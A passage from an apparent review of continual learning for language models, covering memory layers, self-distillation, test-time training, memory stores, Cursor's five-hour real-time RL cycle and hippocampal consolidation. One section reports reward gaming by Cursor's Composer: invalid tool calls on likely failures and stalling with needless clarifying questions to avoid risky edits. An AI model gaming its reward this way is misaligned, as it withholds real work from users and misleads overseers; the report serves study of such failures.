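A long period between updates has some of the same effect as a low learning rate. If 10,000 tokens all push a weight in the same direction, the total is 10,000 times a single push, but if the pushes are random and independent, it is only about 100 times. So the slow blocks mainly learn what many tokens have in common. Behrouz and colleagues also argue that when a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it. The knowledge can then return to the fast block, because training at the slowest level also shapes the faster blocks' starting weights.

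To test the design, they converted Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests where new categories of text arrived in stages, the converted models were more accurate than the same models relying on context alone. They also beat elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, a model with three added memory levels learned the two languages in sequence and came close to what in-context learning achieved on each language separately. The later version with a sleep phase did about as well on this test, so most of the recovery doesn't seem to depend on pausing for sleep.

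Two languages make a short sequence, however, and the schedule is weak because all three blocks in the table change at token 100,000. Behrouz and colleagues note in their sleep proposal that catastrophic forgetting can return when the update periods coincide, since no block then keeps its old contents. Staggering the schedules would avoid this, but the slowest block would still have to change eventually. *Nested Learning* models only the rapid consolidation that follows learning, and describes the brain's offline stage as at least as important.

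### Changing only a few weights

Another way to limit interference is to keep most of the network out of each update. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with a memory layer, which takes the place of one of a transformer's feedforward blocks. Theirs had a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, a list of 1,024 numbers that the slot contributes to the output. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches and blends their values. It does this four times in parallel with different queries. (Despite the name, the slots are weights inside the network, unlike the notes in a memory store.)

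Since each token uses so few slots, one might expect little interference. But when the researchers trained every slot that a new fact activated, the model still forgot a great deal, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They needed to find the slots that were specific to the new fact, and for this they borrowed a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which rates a word highly if it is common in one document and rare elsewhere. The score of a slot is

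(slot's share of all uses in the current batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary training text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every background batch used gets log(1001/1001), which is zero, so the method never picks it for training ahead of a more specific one, however active it is. A slot that appeared in nine background batches has its share multiplied by 4.6, and one that appeared in none by 6.9. The system then trains only the values of the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

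The main test used a model with 1.3 billion weights, which learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. For each fact, the model trained on a batch of paraphrases, and the sparse method changed 500 slots, or 0.05% of the pool. The model then scored lower on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, and by 71% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With sparse updates it fell by 11%, for the same amount of new learning. Models trained with the sparse method also forgot less in a second test, where they learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence.

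Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited it best, which complicates the comparison. But the other methods did no better with the sparse method's optimiser. By the time full fine-tuning had raised the score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.65, the score on NaturalQuestions had dropped from 0.14 to 0.01.

The method protects only the knowledge that the background sample represents. Using the trivia questions themselves as the background made the model forget more of its general knowledge. The sample also stays fixed during training, so it doesn't protect facts the model learns later. That mattered little over 1,000 facts, and the score on the new facts kept rising throughout. But updating 500 slots for each of 1,000 facts could already change up to half the pool, and a system that learned for years would have to reuse slots.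 Some facts needed far fewer slots, and 25 were enough in a couple of the cases the researchers examined, so a method that adjusted the number for each fact could learn more facts before reusing slots.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to existing pretrained models and again found that they learned quickly and forgot little. In the same tests, fully fine-tuned models learned little and did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a second way of scoring slots, the models retained more when the new material gave only a weak training signal. The balance between learning and retention still varied from task to task.

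Isolating knowledge can weaken transfer from one task to another, as Chen and colleagues note. These experiments mostly test separate facts, where transfer matters least and a memory store would also work. Lin and colleagues say the harder goal is a model that gets better at coding or reasoning by learning from its own mistakes, and their results don't yet extend to that.

### Staying close to the original model

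A model can also change many weights and still forget little, if the changes barely affect what it does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two common ways to train a language model on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers, called on-policy data, and earns a reward for the correct ones. The experiments used GRPO, a version of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely.

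The researchers trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-weight model, each on one new task: mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a seven-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. With reinforcement learning, performance on older abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new task but damaged older abilities much more, above all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

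To find out why, they turned to a small network that they could train many times. It had to look at a handwritten digit and answer with any digit of the same parity, so for an even digit, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. It had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it lost. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the new one on the new task. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is

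KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. A simple example shows how the two training methods differ. Suppose that for an even digit the network initially answers "4" half the time, "8" a tenth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. Rewarding every correct answer equally removes the odd digits and keeps the proportions of the rest, which gives "4" five times in six and "8" once in six. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If the supervised examples happen to label this image "8", the network must move to answering "8" every time, and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Both networks are now always right, but one has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution closest to the starting point.

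In the small network, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. (This was KL(original‖new); the reverse, which the example uses, accounted for 93%.) The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers also built supervised examples as close as possible to the network's original answers, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the model's behaviour moves, and learning from its own output is one way to limit that movement.

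Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they did not test the largest models. Reinforcement learning also cannot easily teach a model an arbitrary new fact, because the model can earn a reward only for answers it sometimes gives. And when only one answer is right, there is no other right answer that would change the model less.

### A model as its own teacher

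Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, looked for an equally gentle way to learn from examples. Their method trains a model to do without an example what it can already do when given one. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's example answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

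This works if the example helps the model a lot and changes little else about its behavior. On a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the right example in its context. The model with the example, which serves as the teacher, had a divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the examples.

In the main experiment, a model with seven billion weights learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. The researchers also tested whether the model could learn new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. Some questions were directly about these facts, and others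 required the model to use them indirectly, for example to identify which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions fully correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91 | 100 |

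Almost everything the model could do with an article in front of it ended up in the weights. Self-distillation used 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and took about four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, which was too weak at learning from context to be a useful teacher. It did better by four points at seven billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion. The model still lost some older abilities. It also picked up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

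*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such habits can build up. It tested SDPO, a close variant of the earlier method. The teacher in SDPO sees feedback such as error messages instead of the reliable answer supplied in the earlier method (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). The model learned mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After the first stage it scored 56% on competition mathematics, compared with 45% for GRPO and 33% before training. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped back to 34% and its tool-use score to 10%. Another version collapsed after the third stage and scored close to zero from then on. The model trained with GRPO improved less at each stage but finished above the original model in every category.

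Both methods used on-policy data, so on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the density of the training signal. GRPO scores an answer as a whole, whereas self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher on every token, including the teacher's formatting quirks and faulty reasoning. The teacher's weights are also a running average of the student's, so the student's mistakes gradually enter the teacher, and further training reinforces them in the student.

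The timing of the teacher's updates made a large difference. In the version that collapsed, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after every step, or about 40% over ten steps. In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, the researchers kept the teacher fixed for ten steps and then moved it 40% of the way at once, about the same total distance. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 65% to 72%. Learning did not have to pause, but part of the system had to stay fixed while the rest changed, much as in the designs with fast and slow parts.

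Wang and colleagues also found that after training in one subject, performance mostly improved on very similar and very different tests, and fell most on those in between. For example, training on mathematics raised the score on similar mathematics problems from 74% to 84%, but lowered it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 63% to 59%. Linear models also forget most after a single round when tasks partly overlap. A test that uses only distant subjects could therefore miss most of the forgetting.

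The researchers trained all of these systems on prepared datasets with expert examples or checkable answers, not through live use. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work. The results show that a model can learn several things in succession without replaying old material, but the experiments stopped at three or four tasks, so how long such a sequence could be is still an open question.

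### Weights that change for one session

Some systems already train while they work. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights as it reads, so that they store a compressed version of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that does this by learning to predict each next token of its context. The model can learn quickly in use because it first goes through a long training period, which includes practice at these updates to find starting weights from which they work well.

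The experiments used models with three billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, the model's predictions improved as much as those of a standard transformer, which can access every earlier token. Two other designs that compress the context, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did not improve as much. The model took the same time for each new token however long the text was, so at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than the standard transformer.

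Compression loses detail, though. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope and an older design, Titans, both of which train a memory as they read. On finding the right entry among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, a standard transformer succeeded 61% of the time, Hope 15% and Titans 8%. These memories do better when a model has to combine a few relevant facts from a very long text. On BABILong, which tests this, Hope still performed well at ten million tokens after fine-tuning for the task, while Titans declined beyond one million.

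These weight changes normally disappear when the context ends, which is why Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning. Resetting the weights also prevents one session from damaging the next. A provider that wanted to keep the changes would face the usual problem of forgetting and would have to combine the separately altered weights from many sessions. Test-time training shows that a model can safely change its weights while it works within a single session, but it is weak evidence about lasting learning.

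### Networks that stop learning

Even a network that forgets nothing important may gradually lose its ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. This is a difficulty for the online-update view, which requires a network to keep learning indefinitely. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of a paper that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, demonstrated the problem with thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The researchers tested the network on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks doesn't explain the decline.

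*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem in DQN and Rainbow, two systems that learn video games by trial and error, when the games kept changing. One cause is that some of the network's units stop learning. The most common type of unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, and no gradient passes through it in that state, so a unit that outputs zero for every input cannot learn. Replacing these units with a type that passes on the negative part as a separate signal reduced the loss of plasticity but did not stop new learning from interfering with old.

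Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to fresh random weights, and it maintained plasticity throughout their long series of tasks. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) starts from the fact that linear networks, even deep ones, do not lose plasticity, though they can learn only linear relationships. It proposes a network that passes each signal through both a sine and a cosine. At any point at least one of the two is close to a straight line, so the network keeps some of the plasticity of a linear network while still being able to learn nonlinear relationships.

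Both remedies work during learning, without an offline phase. An offline phase would not solve the problem by itself, because a network that trained on new material every night could lose plasticity too. It is unclear how soon loss of plasticity would affect large language models. In the language-model experiments above, the longest sequence had 1,824 passages of text and many had four tasks or fewer, whereas a system in daily use might be updated thousands of times a year. Companies that periodically retrain from scratch avoid the problem, because each new network starts with fresh weights.

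## The case that memory stores and frequent retraining are enough

The memory-and-retraining view recommends adding written notes to the periodic retraining that some companies already do. A model picks up new information within seconds by reading it, a memory store carries that information into later sessions, and the next version of the model learns whatever proved generally useful. This pairs a fast system with a slow one, as in complementary learning systems theory. But here the fast system is text, which cannot overwrite anything in the weights, and the slow system is a copy of the model that trains while the released version keeps working.

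The notes only have to cover the time until the next version, so the case gets stronger as the update cycle gets shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a cycle of about five hours at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools.

### What context and notes can hold

A model can learn a lot from its context. In the self-distillation experiments above, a model solved every tool-use problem in a test when it had the right example in its context. Contexts have also become large. Grok 4.7 has a standard context of 256,000 tokens and a long one of 500,000, which holds more than 300,000 English words.

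When a long task outgrows even that, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its context with a summary. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its programming model, Composer 2, to write better summaries. During training, an attempt at a task could include several stretches of work linked by the model's own summaries, and the final reward applied to the summaries as well as the work. A summary that left out a crucial detail tended to lower the reward, so training made such summaries less likely. The model made fewer errors with its own summaries than with summaries from a separate prompt, and its own used far fewer tokens. So retraining can also make a model better at learning from text.

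A memory store lasts beyond the session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store made of ordinary files. Managed Agents is a service for running agents, which are models that use tools to work through tasks in many steps. An agent reads and edits the store's files with the same commands it uses for other files. Several agents can share a store under different permissions. For example, they might be able to read an organisation's general notes but change only those about a particular user.

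Files are also easy to inspect and correct. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove something from the history. If a model has learned a falsehood through its weights, developers have no simple way to find the weights responsible and change only those. A company that is accountable for what its system has learned therefore has a good reason to keep recent experience in files for a while, even if it could safely train the model on that experience at once.

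### Revising notes between sessions

Notes accumulate, go out of date and contradict one another. In May 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of a process for tidying them, which it calls "dreaming". The process runs on a schedule, looks for patterns in past sessions and existing memory stores, and reorganises the notes (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Developers can let it change the notes automatically or review the changes first. It has little in common with the dreaming in Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method, which trains the model's weights.

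According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), compaction works within a single conversation, whereas dreaming draws on many sessions and many agents. Dreaming can therefore find a mistake that several agents keep making, a method they have all arrived at, or a preference that a team shares. According to McClelland and colleagues, the brain's slow system finds what many experiences have in common. Dreaming does some of this without changing the model's weights.

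The published evidence that it works consists of customer testimonials on Anthropic's product pages. The legal AI company Harvey says its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have finished at most about 17% of the tasks before. The retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency, and the document-review company Wisedocs credits it with 30% faster verification. The pages don't describe how the customers measured any of this, and a vendor is unlikely to publish disappointing results.

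There is better evidence for a related method. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had a model think about a document before anyone asked a question about it. In their notation, c is the original context, q the question and a the answer:

in advance: S(c) → c′

when the question arrives: T(q, c′) → a

The same unchanged model performs both S and T. In S, it draws inferences from the context and rewrites the context as c′. In T, it answers from c′, which should take less reasoning. The researchers tested this on mathematics problems that they had split into a description of the situation and a question about it.

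With preparation, the models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and 18% on competition problems. It also saved money when several questions shared a context. If the model spends s tokens on preparation, n questions share the result, and each answer takes b tokens, then

cost per question = s/n + 10b

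The factor of 10 comes from the researchers' assumption that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it. With ten questions per context, the average cost fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. When the models could think at length before answering, they did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared text contained material irrelevant to the question. Giving them five versions of the prepared text together also generally worked better than giving them ten. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant material.

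Behrouz and colleagues object that this kind of method uses computation to process the context and does not train the model. Supporters of the memory-and-retraining view can accept that description. The experiment shows that a system can benefit from reworking stored material in idle time, even if its weights never change. The same work could be done at other times, but idle periods are convenient because more computing capacity is free.

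### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Companies usually train programming models on simulated tasks. The computer that carries out the model's commands is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. Cursor therefore also trains its Composer models on real users' reactions, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning.

The cycle starts with people using the current checkpoint. Cursor records how they respond to the model's work, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, and uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users begin to produce data for the next one. The process takes about five hours, so the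 model can change several times a day.

Cursor ran an A/B test of a new version of Composer 1.5 against the old one. With the new version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles these gains took or how uncertain the figures are.

The improvements are real but modest, and longer training runs produced much larger ones. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, after further pre-training on code and a large run of reinforcement learning in simulated environments. The two sets of figures measure different things, but they suggest that the five-hour cycle mainly refines a model's behaviour and that new abilities still come from slower training.

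Fast retraining matters partly because it keeps the data on-policy, meaning that the data comes from the model being updated. Suppose a model asks a needless question in 30% of sessions, and an update based on users' reactions halves that to 15%. If the next update still used sessions from the old version, it would be based on the old rate of 30% and make an equally strong correction again. A few such updates might stop the model from asking questions even when it should. Jackson and colleagues give this over-optimisation as one reason to train on data from the current checkpoint or one very close to it.

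A short delay doesn't mean that the system learns from few examples. Users' reactions are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues found that they needed large batches to make progress. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 20% of answers draw a dissatisfied reply, and that a better version lowers this by 3.13%, to about 19.4%. If p is the original rate and d the difference between the two, the number of answers needed from each version for d to reach twice its standard error is

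n ≈ 8 × p × (1 − p) / d²

which comes to about 33,000. A busy service can collect that many very quickly, but it has still learned one small thing from tens of thousands of experiences. A note can record a user's correction after a single one.

Supporters of memory stores and frequent retraining consider this division of labour sensible. A correction that matters to one customer goes into that customer's notes, while a habit that annoys thousands of people affects the reward used in retraining and so changes the weights.

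### Two ways the model gamed its reward

Training on live reactions also gives a model many chances to earn reward without doing what users want. Composer often calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. A failed task earned a negative reward, but a task with an invalid call earned no reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by giving those examples a negative reward too.

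The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking too often, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

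Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where it raises the score. That is plausible for cheating that users notice and the reward reflects. But in both cases, the fault lay in how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards, and its staff had to find it. With frequent updates, a company can remove a bad habit within hours, but the model can also acquire one that quickly.

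### Which parts of the delay computing can shorten

How much shorter could the cycle become? It helps to write it as a sum:

update cycle = feedback delay + collection + training + evaluation + release

Cursor has published only the total, so the hours in the table are invented. The last column assumes that ten times as much computing power makes training and evaluation ten times as fast.

| Term | What determines it | Hours | Hours with ten times the computing |
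|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | How soon the outcome is clear and the user reacts | 1 | 1 |
| Collection | Examples needed, divided by examples arriving per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Amount of computing, and how many steps must follow one another | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Evaluation | Number and length of the tests | 1 | 0.1 |
| Release | Transferring and loading the new weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 5 | 2.75 |

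Ten times the computing makes this cycle less than twice as fast, because most of what remains is waiting for people.

The feedback delay may well grow. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. If the feedback delay in the table rose to eight hours, the cycle would take 12 hours, and ten times the computing power would cut it only to 9.75 hours. Faster hardware would shorten the time the agent spends working, but not the wait for a user who is asleep or in a meeting. On longer tasks, though, the user judges a finished result, so each reaction is more informative and training might need fewer of them.

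The speed of collection depends on traffic, so a service with a tenth of Cursor's users would need ten times as long to gather the same batch, however many chips it had.

Training benefits most from more computing, though only up to a point. A company can spread a single step over more chips, but it has to run the steps in order because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

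Automated tests can run in parallel, so more computing power shortens evaluation until the longest single test sets the limit. An A/B test has to run until users have produced enough reactions. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor suggested replacing an evaluation once models score around 90% on it, which requires devising a harder one. According to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026), verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development as agents write more of the code. It could become the biggest bottleneck for model updates too, especially if each checkpoint also needs safety testing.

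Updated weights can already be released quickly. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, which would fill roughly a terabyte at one byte each, but a step of reinforcement learning changes them so little that the compressed differences take up only a few gigabytes. During training, Cursor sent these differences to servers in the United States and Europe after every step, without delaying the next one.

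A company could release checkpoints more often by overlapping the cycles, collecting data for one update while training the previous one. This would shorten the interval between releases but not the time from an experience to its effect on the model. It would also make the data less on-policy, since each update would train on data from users of an older version.

The waiting in these five terms comes from people, traffic and tests, and the model keeps serving users throughout. The five-hour cycle is good evidence against the view that learning needs slow offline consolidation, because Cursor improved a large model repeatedly without a separate consolidation phase. It is weaker evidence about forgetting because, although Cursor tested each checkpoint for regressions, it has not published how well abilities that its users rarely need held up over hundreds of updates.

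### After SpaceX bought Cursor

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor said this would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train models. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that connects models to users' code and tools. The company could therefore still collect the same kind of feedback, and it has more computing power to train models on it.

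But Cursor's recent announcements describe slower training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, explains several new methods and does not mention the five-hour cycle. Neither does *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a larger model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates it to 8 July. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor users' interactions with code and software tools. Grok 4.6 followed in August, after SpaceXAI trained the Grok 4.5 checkpoint further, partly on anonymised records of work in Cursor. For Grok 4.7, the companies switched to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning.

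Users' experience still reaches the weights, but the documented interval is now weeks. Robinson's talk describes a similar arrangement at Cursor. The company uses user feedback and A/B tests to find what a model does badly, then builds tests and practice tasks around those weaknesses for the next training run. Robinson called this slow when a company can do only one big run at a time, and expected more computing power to allow several at once.

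Some delays have little to do with computing or users. Musk said in November that Grok 4.8 had taken longer partly because his engineers had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The five-hour cycle shows what is possible for a specialised model with a large, active user base, but it isn't evidence that the interval between major versions is shrinking to match.

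### Retraining with old data mixed in

Besides better habits, a general model has to learn new facts as the world changes. Continued pre-training, in which an existing model trains further on new text, is a cheaper alternative to retraining from scratch if the model can learn the new material without forgetting what it learned before.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on 11 years of web pages. They divided the pages into 114 monthly batches, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with up to three billion weights on the batches in order. They used 110 billion tokens of training for the first month, to produce a usable model, and about one billion or three billion for each later month, depending on the total budget. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data, each on all the months up to its cutoff date.

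Perplexity measured how well the models predicted unseen pages from every month. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The best method combined replay with a learning rate that rose and fell within each month, reaching a lower peak each time. A fixed share of each month's training, half in the main experiments, used the new month's data, and the rest was spread evenly over data from all the earlier months. A model trained this way nearly matched the series of retrained models with 2.6 times less computing, using 440 billion tokens in total compared with their 1.16 trillion.

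Without replay, the models learned each new month well but had forgotten a lot of the older material after a few years. Changing only the learning rate, or penalising changes to the model, did not prevent enough of this forgetting. But when replay gave every month seen so far an equal share of training, the hundredth month got only 1% of its own training budget, and the models learned recent material poorly.

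The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Replaying old data helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a stable programming library. It made the models worse on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Forgetting how an old version of PyTorch worked can help if the model would otherwise recommend that version.

This is the strongest evidence for the retraining half of the memory-and-retraining view. The sequence had 113 updates, far more than the three or four tasks in most of the experiments with online updates, and the method was ordinary training with old data mixed in. But the models were small, and the researchers tested them before the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. A learning rate that keeps falling would also eventually leave the model unable to learn much,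 so a company would have to raise the rate or train a new model from scratch.

Replay also requires a company to keep its old data. Li and colleagues note that this is difficult when data expires and the company has to remove it. A model that generates its own replay examples, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments, might avoid part of this problem.

### Skills that are hard to write down

The main objection to relying on notes is that they can't capture tacit skill. People don't learn the violin from written instructions alone, and a skilled programmer could write down only part of how they know where to look first in an error message or when a design is about to become unmanageable. A model also has to find and read a note each time it needs it, which takes up room in the context, whereas it can use a skill in its weights directly.

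Cursor's results suggest that training can greatly improve a model. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot. Cursor's training raised its score on CursorBench from 36.0% to 61.3%. Cursor did not test how much good notes alone could have raised the score, but they probably would not have produced most of that gain.

Supporters of the memory-and-retraining view can reply that notes only have to hold what can be written down, and only until the next version. Retraining supplies the rest. It can even teach a model to do without a note what it first needed the note to do, as the training of Composer 2.5 shows. An attempt at a long task may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. So Cursor inserted a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder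 of the available tools. For that turn only, it then used self-distillation, with the model that had the hint as teacher and the same model without it as student. Afterwards the model should avoid the mistake without the hint.

Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. But it wrote the hints as part of its own training process rather than taking them from working agents' notes, so it has not shown the full process of turning a user's correction into a lasting skill. The method also works only if the hint already changes what the model does. If nobody can put the skill into words, the model has to learn it from rewards, which takes many more examples.

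That leaves skills that are both tacit and rare. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but a single organisation produces little data. A company with 50 programmers who each make 40 requests a day would generate 2,000 requests a day. An A/B test would need about 65,000 answers across the two versions to detect the small improvement in the earlier calculation, which would take this company about a month. More computing would not make the answers arrive sooner, so a system that had to learn such a skill quickly would need to learn more from each example.

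## What brains show about the speed of consolidation

The slow-offline view takes two claims from biology, that the neocortex needs weeks or longer to take over a memory from the hippocampus and that it does most of this work during sleep. Either claim could be true without the other, since consolidation might take months but continue while the animal is awake, or it might happen during sleep but finish in a single night. The delay might also come from a constraint computers don't have, such as the time neurons need to grow new connections.

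### Memory loss after hippocampal damage

The oldest evidence that consolidation is slow is that damage to the hippocampus erases recent memories but spares old ones, the pattern of amnesia behind complementary learning systems theory. According to the 2024 review *Memory persistence*, the brain becomes able to recall a memory without the hippocampus weeks or months after learning. Cheng (2013), in *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory*, notes that several species show the same pattern of amnesia.

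Slow changes also appear in healthy animals. *Retrosplenial cortex in spatial memory* describes rats that had learned to find a hidden platform in a pool. When they recalled its position, activity in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, rose with the age of the memory, significantly so between 14 and 30 days after learning. *Neocortical synaptic engrams for remote contextual memories* reports on mice that had received shocks in a particular cage. After 28 days, in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the neurons that held the memory had stronger synapses with one another than with other neurons. The retrosplenial cortex didn't show this difference, so the slow change doesn't affect the whole neocortex equally.

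The pattern of memory loss shows when the neocortex no longer needs the hippocampus, but not when the neocortex starts to learn or for how much of the time in between it is learning. Cheng also lists exceptions to the pattern, experiments in which hippocampal damage destroyed old memories of places and frightening surroundings as well as recent ones. Some researchers suspect that patients who seem to keep their old memories know the facts of their lives only as they know any other facts, and no longer recall the events themselves.

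### Interrupting and strengthening replay

In the hippocampus, each "place cell" fires when an animal is at a particular spot, so a run through a maze makes these cells fire in sequence. Later, while the animal sleeps or rests, the same cells often fire again in the same order or in reverse. This replay is much faster than the original run and often accompanies brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. German, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* that the ripples are synchronised with activity in the neocortex, which suggests that the neocortex is taking in the information.

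Experiments that manipulate ripples or the brain's response to them support this. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) trained rats to find food in a maze with eight arms. For an hour after each day's training, while the rats rested and slept, electrical pulses interrupted their ripples. These rats learned the maze more slowly than controls that received the same pulses just after their ripples. In *Hippocampo-cortical coupling mediates memory consolidation during sleep*, Maingret, Girardeau and colleagues (2016) let rats explore two objects for three minutes, which is normally too short for them to remember the objects' positions the next day. While the rats then slept, the researchers stimulated the neocortex right after each ripple, which strengthened the neocortex's response. The next day these rats noticed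 that an object had moved, and rats that received the stimulation at other times did not.

So replay during sleep helps a memory last until the next day, at least in rats. But these experiments changed replay while the rats slept, so they are evidence about replay more than about sleep. Interrupting replay in awake rats also impairs spatial learning, according to Cheng.

### How much sleep improves memory

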